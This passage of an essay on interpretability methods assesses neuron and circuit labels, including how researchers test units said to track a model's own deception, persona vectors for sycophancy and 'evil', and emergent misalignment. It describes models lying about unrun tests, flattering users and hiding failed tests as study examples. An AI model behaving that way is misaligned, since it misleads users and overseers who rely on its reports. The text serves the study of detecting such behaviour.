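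Counting poles also makes the last figure look better, because a neuron with one job when positive and a different one when negative counts as two clean poles. If the two poles of each neuron were independent, 90% clean poles would mean that 81% of neurons were clean at both ends, and many of those would have two jobs. Counting poles may still be right, since the two signs have opposite effects on the next layer. *I Can See Everything*, which is broadly enthusiastic about the essay, also denies that the figures show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

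Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and notes that the share depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, judging them by their strong activations. His neuron for the *Titanic* also activates more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so whether it represents a single thing is a matter of judgement. Some of its apparently unrelated activity occurred where the next word was "boat", a pattern the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

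Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports. He has a good point about labels. Somebody searching a model's activity for steam engines would not think to check a neuron called "*Titanic*", or predict that one called "iy" responds to "do it yourself". Cammarata would reply that *why* things share a neuron matters more than how many there are. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand how networks learn, but readers could mistake "90% have one main job" for a claim about how well a label describes a neuron.

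### Labels too broad to fail

The dispute is partly about a problem that affects every unifying label, which is that people can fail to notice what the items have in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle components, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin, which seem unrelated until somebody notices that Italy makes all of them.

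How strongly eight matching examples support a label depends on how strictly the label is applied. If "made in Italy" covers anything that some Italian firm produces, it might fit half of all goods. Eight goods chosen at random would then all fit with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Someone who thought of 1,000 equally loose labels, based on other countries, materials or uses, should expect about four of them to fit any given eight goods, so eight matches are almost no evidence for a loose label. But if the label covers only goods that the text identifies as Italian, and these are one in fifty, the probability that eight random goods all fit is about 1 in 39 trillion, so the same eight examples can be excellent evidence for the strict label.

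A researcher can also test the strict label on new examples. If it is right, the neuron should be active on an Italian espresso machine and inactive on kiwifruit from New Zealand. If the neuron responds to New Zealand kiwifruit as well as Italian, the label is wrong, even if it fits everything on the original list. A label such as "manufactured or traded goods" would pass both tests, but only because it rules out so little.

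One of Cammarata's own examples does much better by this standard. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing base64. The decoded base64 contained words with "pr", and the Bengali had the same explanation. This unifying label can be tested precisely, without deciding whether two ideas are related, because base64 follows fixed rules. When "pr" falls at the start of a three-character block and a lower-case letter comes next, the code always begins "cHJ". The neuron should therefore respond to strings with that beginning and not to most others.

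"V shape" falls between these cases. It makes real predictions about drawings and photographs, but someone who knows the neuron is active can find a V in many pictures. Cammarata's curve study had the same weakness when his team went back to unexplained images and found faint curves in them. So someone who can't see the activations should decide which pictures contain a V.

### The return to neurons

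Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. The model sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it, then tested the descriptions in several ways, including on inputs the agents had not seen.

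A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the test catches labels that are plainly wrong, but being too broad lowers a label's score only slightly. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado and an agent labels it "American places". If 3% of random passages mention an American place, the label correctly classifies every Colorado passage and 97% of the random ones, for an accuracy of 98.5% on equal numbers of each.

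The other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Someone given only the description "American places" might well write about Ohio, so success here suggests that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most strongly, though it doesn't show what else activates it.

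Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into modes, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them, rather than checking whether its top examples look alike. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, but the neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado". They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Some labelling methods for image networks, such as Linear Explanations and Clustered Compositional Explanations, also give a neuron several concepts. A short list of meanings is easier to prove wrong than a single word broad enough to cover them all.

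These results mostly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues defend that choice by showing that weak ones matter little. In one model, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's active experts, and the loss, which measures the model's errors in predicting text, rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that other models needed a much larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Explaining a larger model may therefore require more neurons, even if those neurons are tidier.

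*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how readable neurons look also depends on the dataset, and notes that a main purpose of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed from one dataset to another are a reason to take this argument seriously.

A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the signal that later layers read. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic label neurons by what they add to this signal as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of a Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic from its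 inputs alone, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure would miss a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative, because it can't be both at the same time. The measure is also about output, and a neuron that always promotes "John" may still be a poor detector of any one subject. Even so, the result is better evidence for a use claim than a set of similar top examples, particularly because Shone and Dunlap checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off.

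Their results on facts support part of each view. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as the distributed view predicts. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they could be interpreted individually even though none represented the whole fact. A companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine evidence from the whole layer.

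Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times describes it, concerns such combinations. A neuron for pointed objects might represent something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active, and accurate labels for the two neurons would not reveal this. Similarly, in the cat, chair and bread example, a researcher could list everything that activates each of the three neurons and still not know that the network uses them in pairs.

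## Crediting units with traits such as deception or a persona

Neurons that track a feeling or a social cue are among the most common that Cammarata has found. *I Can See Everything* quotes one of his examples, a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Even if such a label is accurate, it doesn't specify whose feeling the neuron tracks. It could be the writer's or a character's, and when the model is producing the text, some readers will take it to be the model's own. Neuron 212 doesn't raise this problem, because nobody would mistake snow for a property of the photograph network. A "deception" unit does, because it could warn people that the model is misleading them if it tracks the model's own deception, but not if it tracks stories about liars.

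### Lying and text about lying

A unit that is active on text about lying could be tracking the word "lie", any discussion of deception, a lie that a character tells, or a lie that the model tells its user. These possibilities predict activity on different texts:

| Text | Word "lie" | Discussion of deception | Character's lie | Model's own lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A golfer studies the lie of the ball | Yes | No | No | No |
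| An essay explains how con artists win trust | No | Yes | No | No |
| A thief in a story tells the police he was at home | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model reports a test result for a test it never ran | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model admits it skipped the test and adds that a made-up result would be a lie | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Top-activating examples rarely show which column a unit belongs in, because a novel about a fraudster is likely to contain the word, the subject and the character's lies together. If the probe dataset consists of text that people wrote, the examples cannot include the model's own lies. A researcher who adds the model's replies must also show that a false statement was a lie and not a mistake, perhaps by checking that the model gives the right answer when it has no reason to mislead. Even then, a single lie is not enough to establish a trait.

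In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features to find features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model. They warned readers not to read too much into these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. For a few simpler features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they tried to show that the concept is present when the feature is active and that changing the feature has a relevant effect. A deception feature could pass both tests and still track only the topic of deception. Some of their features respond both to a thing and to discussion of it, such as code with security flaws and text about such flaws. A deception feature like that would be active both when the model lied and when it honestly answered a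 question about lying.

A unit's effect on the model's identity is also not enough to credit the unit with a trait or persona. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that when Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model answered as if it were the bridge. A topic feature therefore produced a persona. Similarly, turning up a feature for stories about con artists might make a model behave like a con artist, even if the feature plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

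Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, are similarly careful about what an ethics label shows. They recorded the model's most prominent neurons on 54 moral prompts and used automatic descriptions to decide which neurons concerned ethics. About 5% did. On trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five, the highest-ranked ethics neuron typically came third, compared with ninth on other moral prompts. Dasdan and colleagues take the label to describe what the activity is about, and leave testing whether it influences the verdict to future interventions. A high rank doesn't establish that influence, and the 5% share doesn't measure it either, since a model could reach a moral judgement through neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics.

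Automatic labels are a poor guide to the difference. Neuronpedia lists one feature both as "punctuation and code" and as a detector of tokens that assign the assistant's persona. It lists another, from an autoencoder that Andy Arditi published for a project on misaligned personas, both as "telling stories" and as a detector of past-tense phrases such as "I was". A researcher looking for personas will be tempted to believe the more interesting label in each pair.

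### Starting from the model's own behaviour

Persona vectors avoid part of this problem, because researchers build them from what a model does instead of from what it reads. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic start with a definition of a trait, such as sycophancy. They record a model's activations when it displays the trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

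The Decoder reports tests on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the "evil" vector led to unethical suggestions, the sycophancy vector to lavish praise, and the hallucination vector to an invented recipe for Martian soup.

The subtraction can still mix a trait with a topic. Evil replies probably mention victims and weapons more often than kind ones, so the "evil" vector may partly represent violence. Better evidence that the vectors track traits comes from using them to screen training data. This screening found examples that promote a trait, including some that looked harmless to people or that a language-model judge could not flag. A direction that tracked only violent vocabulary would probably miss such examples.

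Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then behave badly in unrelated conversations (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared sparse autoencoder features before and after this training and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active. Turning it up made an ordinary model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned one behave better. The word "persona" came from the text on which the feature was most active, much of which was quotations from morally dubious characters. The case for crediting the feature with a trait rests on its link to the model's behaviour after training, since those examples alone would support only a label about fiction.

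*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the idea to a chatbot's whole identity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out*, the researchers had versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 play 275 roles and looked for the main direction along which the roles differ. The tutor and adviser roles are near the trained assistant, and the ghost, hermit and bard roles are at the far end. Pushing a model towards that end made it more likely to claim other identities. Llama called itself "a cartographer of the unseen" when instructed to play a researcher.

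This direction does more than sort roles, which makes "Assistant" more than just a name for it. Models also drifted along it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, but not while coding. Keeping activations within their normal range along this direction cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. "Theatrical" might describe the far end equally well, but it gives less reason to expect that keeping activations in that range would reduce harmful replies.

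Other researchers look for traits in individual neurons. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) compares how often each neuron is active in replies with and without a trait, topic by topic, and assigns the neuron to the trait if the difference exceeds 10%. How strict this threshold is depends on the sample size. With 100 independent replies on each side, a neuron that is active half the time and unrelated to the trait would differ by more than 10 percentage points about 14% of the time. *DPN-LE* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs of replies per trait and accounts for how much each neuron's activity varies. Its changes to only 0.5% of neurons control personality about as well as competing methods and do less damage to reasoning. Larger samples reduce chance differences, but they don't remove differences in subject or style that always accompany the trait.

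Style can be part of a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) sorts the features of personas into concepts and tones. At one layer, a persona's tones include "conversational" and "warm", but it has no concepts above the study's cut-off. Separating the two at least shows whether a persona label is based on what the model talks about or how it talks.

### How often one push produces a persona

The evidence for a trait neuron is sometimes a single alarming reply. VTC News' *Chatbot AI trở nên độc ác* reports that a user of the social network X amplified one neuron in Qwen3.8 27B, and the chatbot then wrote about people burning to death and captives dying slowly in cages. One commenter wondered whether this was the honesty neuron, revealing what the model had been hiding. Because the reply fits "honesty" as well as it fits "cruelty", it isn't a good reason to trust either label.

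It also matters how often pushing an arbitrary neuron produces an equally striking result. *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous website from October 2026, provides a count for Qwen3-8B. It pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons separately, first up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" The model normally replies that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud, but when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up, it replied, "I am a smallpox virus."

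The push adds more of w, the fixed vector that the neuron contributes to the signal h:

h ← h ± αr × w/‖w‖

Here r is the typical length of h after that layer, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and α is the strength. The library's makers began at α = 1.25, so the push was longer than the typical signal it was added to. When the reply was incoherent they tried 1, 0.75 and 0.5 in turn, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. This took 1,891,603 replies for 884,736 trials, with another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as the judge. In 34,220 trials the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, a rate of

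34,220 / 884,736 ≈ 3.9%

If a researcher picks n of these trials at random, her chance of getting at least one persona is about 1 − (1 − 0.0387)ⁿ.

| Trials | Chance of at least one persona | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 18 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 98% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39 |

Someone who makes 100 random pushes and reports the one striking reply has therefore found what nearly anyone would find. The library also contains 35,074 off-topic replies and 8,827 in which the model was still an assistant, but a very odd one. If these also count as striking, the rate rises to 8.8%, and eight random pushes give a better than even chance of at least one striking reply.

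A narrower prediction is harder to satisfy by luck. Suppose one persona in a hundred is a liar or a criminal. A random push then produces a liar or a criminal about 0.04% of the time, and the researcher needs roughly 1,800 trials for an even chance of seeing one. If she names a single neuron in advance and the first push produces the liar she predicted, luck is a poor explanation. But a search of the whole model should turn up about 340 such replies by luck alone.

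These rates belong to one model, one question and one recipe, and no person has checked the judge's categories. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies also change when the computer processes them in different batches. Clear personas were more stable. Of the 580 that were rerun in three batch layouts, 536 appeared again, so most of them are real effects of the push.

It is less clear what the effect shows about the neuron. The question "Who are you?" prompts an answer that begins "I am", so a neuron that makes the model more likely to mention smallpox could lead it to say "I am smallpox". The same neuron might also make the model add smallpox to a soup recipe. If so, the neuron should be credited with a topic, and the persona in the answer comes from the question.

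Benjamin Breen built a similar library for Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen warns that the samples do not establish rates for the whole model, because the search concentrated on later layers. A further search covered 5,984 pushes to single neurons and 1,668 trials with pairs. An AI system, Codex, then selected 42 discoveries for surprise, specificity and readability, or about one for every 182 trials. Readers can use these counts to account for selection when they judge the 42 discoveries.

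Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* presents 14 neurons that change which country Qwen3.5-4B assigns a territory to. Its ten prompts were "chosen to make the neuron's influence visible", so they can show that a neuron is able to change an answer, but not how often it does.

### Controls for a trait claim

The most direct way to separate a trait from its topic is to vary them independently. Suppose a researcher collects replies in which the model is honest or deceptive, and in which the text does or does not mention lying. An invented "deception" unit has these average activations:

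| | Model is honest | Model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Text does not mention lying | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Text mentions lying | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Mentioning lying adds about 4 to the unit's activation, while deception adds only 0.1 or 0.2 when the mention is held fixed. A researcher would miss this if she got her deceptive replies by telling the model to lie and her honest ones from ordinary conversations. She would compare 4.3 with 0.2 and conclude that the unit was an excellent deception detector. Testing the unit on replies in which the model describes somebody else's lie, or plays a liar in a story at the user's request, would narrow the label further.

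Interventions need controls too. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) looked for a neuron that makes a chatbot character emotionally distant. They first tried four published recipes for changing a model's persona with one neuron, but none gave the style they wanted. The "Partner" neuron made the model use words such as "partner", and the "Sleepy" neuron made it mention sleep. They then wrote eight pairs of replies, each with a guarded and an eager version, and compared the activations in Qwen3.5-4B, which led them to neuron 7515 in layer 9.

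To test it, they used new prompts and pushed three random neurons from the same layer equally hard. The push was 0.3 on a scale like the library's, so about a quarter as strong as the library's first attempt. Three language models rated each reply's distance from 1 to 5 without knowing which neuron had produced it:

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
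| Three random neurons | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |

The three random neurons also made the character more distant. The most effective of them had 38% to 48% of the chosen neuron's effect, depending on the rater. Without this control, all of the change would have been credited to neuron 7515. But with only three random neurons, the chosen neuron would have a one in four chance of having the largest effect even if it were no different from the others.

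A second experiment makes luck a less likely explanation. Chawla and Dhiman switched the push between warm and cool during conversations, with 24 planned changes of mood. The raters judged that the character followed 18 to 21 of these changes when neuron 7515 was pushed, and 7 to 9 when a random neuron was pushed. Blind grading matters because a grader who expects a reply to sound distant can easily read that into it. When a person compared pairs of replies blind, many pairs seemed about the same. Where the reviewer saw a difference, they judged the chosen neuron's reply more distant.

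Results outside the original setting support a more limited label. On six ordinary tasks without the character prompt, the same push lowered average warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06. With the character prompt, the model sometimes answered "what is 9 times 6" with "Who cares about math", which sounds more like indifference than distance. Chawla and Dhiman therefore describe the neuron as a control that depends on context. They did not test whether it is also active on text about aloof people, so it is unknown whether the neuron has a topic as well.

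*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) studies a different habit, calling external tools unnecessarily, and uses a tighter control. It compares the selected neurons with random groups of the same size, spread over the same layers. In Qwen models, steering the selected neurons removed 79% to 100% of the unneeded calls, while steering random ones did little. In Llama, steering the selected neurons lowered the study's measure of the problem from 0.228 to 0.101, while steering random ones lowered it to 0.201. The neurons that a probe relied on most to detect the habit were no better than controls at changing it, so a unit that is useful for detecting a trait can be of little use for controlling it.

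Comparing two neurons at the same steering strength can be unfair. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) finds that single-neuron steering works only within a range of strengths that differs between neurons, and that the model's output collapses beyond that range. A random neuron might look ineffective only because the chosen strength was wrong for it. Testing each neuron at several strengths avoids this. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching neurons off can also give counterintuitive results for neurons linked to emotions.

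### Trait labels without a known mechanism

People credit one another with traits without knowing the mechanism behind them. Someone who calls a colleague cautious has seen her double-check bookings and expects her to read a contract before signing it. The label is justified if these expectations keep coming true. A defender of trait labels can apply the same standard to a unit. If increasing the unit's activity makes a model deceptive in many settings, and its activity predicts deception in settings that were not used to identify it, then "deception" is a reasonable label even if no one can explain how the unit works.

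Some of the best evidence for trait labels has this form, including the training examples that persona vectors flagged. Shone and Dunlap provide more. They found that steering a model with the vectors that single neurons add to the signal works about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that models had been deliberately given, including emergent misalignment. An auditor can confirm a suspicion by prompting the model, so a label is useful for auditing even if it only suggests where to look.

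The defence works for the claims that researchers have tested. Successful steering justifies saying that a unit can make a model deceptive. To serve as an alarm, the unit must be active when the model deceives someone unprompted and inactive otherwise. Suppose it is active on 90% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among a million replies, it gives 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

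New predictions also have to cover more than one kind of deception. *I Can See Everything* reports that Cammarata regards "deception" as a useful first description, but expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety. One group of neurons might be involved when a model flatters a user with a falsehood, and another when it hides a failed test. A unit found from examples of flattery could then pass every check on new flattery but fail to activate when the model hides a failed test.

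## Crediting functions to circuits

If different groups of neurons contribute to different kinds of deception, a label for any single neuron leaves out most of the explanation. To give the whole explanation, researchers credit a function to a circuit, a set of connected units that carry it out together. Such a claim labels many parts and describes how they interact, so it can be wrong in more ways than "neuron 212 represents snow". But researchers also have more chances to catch a mistake, because each label has to fit with the others.

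### Building a circuit claim

The best-known circuit in a language model handles a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually build an account of such a behaviour in four steps:

1. Choose some prompts and a score, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John".
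2. Treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and layers of neurons, or sometimes single features, and an edge joins each node to every later one that reads its output.
3. Patch the nodes or edges to see how much each affects the score, and keep those with the largest effects.
4. Label the parts that remain and describe how they produce the answer together.

Patching millions of features one at a time would take too long, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, estimate their effects together. Suppose the prompt is "The teacher", the patch comes from "The teachers", and the score m is the model's preference for "are" over "is". For a feature with activation a,

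effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a on the patch prompt − a on the original)

If the slope is 0.4 and the feature rises from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 1.2. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features.

Researchers then have to decide how large an effect must be for a node to count as part of the circuit. Marks and colleagues studied sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", and chose their threshold to keep the number of nodes they had to label manageable. This left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both sets had a clear interpretation, in which the nodes detect the subject's number and carry it past the clause to the verb, but each set accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

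Researchers also choose the prompts and labels. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looked for features that help GPT-2 complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The researchers ranked features by their influence on this one prompt, then picked some that were particularly clear or interesting. One of these affected the answer only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14, so the researchers would have missed it if they had used a prompt about 1790.

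Another feature was most active just before large years in lists of dates, which suggests the label "greater than", but "large number" fits its effect better. It promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Goodfire suggests the mismatch may arise because the calculation isolates one feature from the others it normally works with.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

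Researchers judge a finished circuit by three standards. It is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when an experimenter switches off everything else. It is complete if it contains everything relevant to the task, so that the rest of the model fails without it. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Marks and colleagues measure the first of these as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

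where m(M) is the full model's average score, m(C) is the score after setting everything outside the circuit to its average activation, and m(∅) is the score after doing the same to the whole model. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Applying the formula to the rest of the model measures completeness, and the ideal result is then 0.

A circuit's score depends on which edges the experimenter leaves active. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping only the edges a search had selected with keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved. Keeping every outgoing edge raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

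A circuit's score also depends on the prompts used to find it, and searching on the same prompts used for scoring doesn't always give the best score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on plain two-person IOI prompts had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those prompts, while a circuit found on prompts with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain ones.

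Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three standards into strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score should no longer vary with the full model's score from prompt to prompt.
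- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning the circuit was part of the model's design and the right answer was known in advance.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Reverse a sequence; calculate the share of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
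| Induction | Complete "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" came earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in a description of Python code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Complete the sentence with "Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete the date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models, and the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2. The failures are more informative than some of the passes, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they detect no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

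Of the circuits that failed, those for IOI and greater-than were still more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits therefore seem to include much of what matters for their tasks, but whether a circuit includes a particular edge is weak evidence of whether that edge matters.

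### Do the other labels settle the matter?

A defender of circuits can argue that a label in a circuit is tested more strictly than a label for a single unit, because a wrong label should eventually conflict with the labels around it. Part of the case for curve detectors, for example, was that they receive input from line detectors and send output to circle detectors.

A small invented network that computes XOR shows how far this argument applies. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

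u = max(0, 2(x + y) − 1)

v = max(0, 3 − 2(x + y))

output = max(0, 3 − u − v)

| Inputs equal to 1 | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who counts any activation above 0 as a signal will label u "at least one" and v "at most one", and conclude that the output requires both signals. One who counts only activations above 2 will label u "both" and v "neither", and conclude that the output requires both signals to be absent. Both accounts fit every input and output. Checking each label against the others rules out a mixture of the two accounts. For example, if u were "both" and v were "at most one", they would give the same pair of signals when no inputs are on as when one is, although the output differs. But this check doesn't show which of the two consistent accounts is right.

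An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. When exactly one input is 1, the researcher sets u to 0. The first account predicts that the output will switch off, and the second predicts that it will stay on. The output rises to 2, which favours the second account.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the argument on networks small enough for a computer to try every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, and 85 of its possible circuits computed the function perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". Each label had to follow from the labels of the neuron's inputs and agree with its activations, the constraint the defence relies on. A circuit still had 535.8 acceptable sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 across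 the 85 circuits.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so even passing every intervention test did not identify a single explanation.

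Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has very little to fit. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. More varied behaviour therefore narrows the choice, as the defence would predict. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 circuits still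 reproduced the work of the last few layers.

### Rival circuits in language models

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, but researchers can search for rivals. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name every time when run alone. They shared only 96 edges, while random selections of those sizes from the model's roughly 32,500 edges would share about 46. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, so both circuits look faithful and complete. Chen and colleagues eventually found 20 good circuits, and the number of edges common to all of them fell as they found more.

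Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid mechanism among many. They distinguish this from backup pathways, which take over only after damage. But there are so many ways to choose about 1,200 edges out of 32,500 that the search may have assembled a small network that solves the task in a way the intact model never does. Running the same search on GPT-2 with random weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

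Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search without steering it away from circuits they had already found. The model's task was to copy a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C it should predict D. They varied how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran the search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models. The resulting 75 circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences could be mistaken for evidence that the models copy rare tokens by a special mechanism.

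When they tested each circuit on the other bands, the apparent specialisation disappeared. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in every model but the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits. As a check, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the same analysis detected the difference.

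The two studies are compatible. Ordinary searches tend to return circuits that share a core but differ elsewhere, while a search that penalises overlap can find circuits with almost nothing in common. In both cases, a difference between two circuits is poor evidence that the model uses two mechanisms, and researchers should at least repeat the search before treating an edge as important.

### Causal abstraction in random networks

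Interventions are also much weaker evidence if a researcher can choose too freely where in the network a variable is. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable in the network has the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm. The map might match a variable to a single neuron, a direction, or something far more complicated.

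Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and choose an activation that later layers will turn into the right answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

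Interventions can match an algorithm's predictions even when the network does not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an IOI algorithm with one variable, which records whether the first or the second person named is doing the giving. With a flexible map, interventions on untrained Pythia models with random weights produced the algorithm's predicted answer 100% of the time.

Maps limited to directions, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in the model with 410 million parameters only after training, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. So a successful intervention along a direction is still some evidence, provided that the network stores the variable along a direction. The intervention alone cannot justify that assumption.

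### Anthropic's attribution graphs

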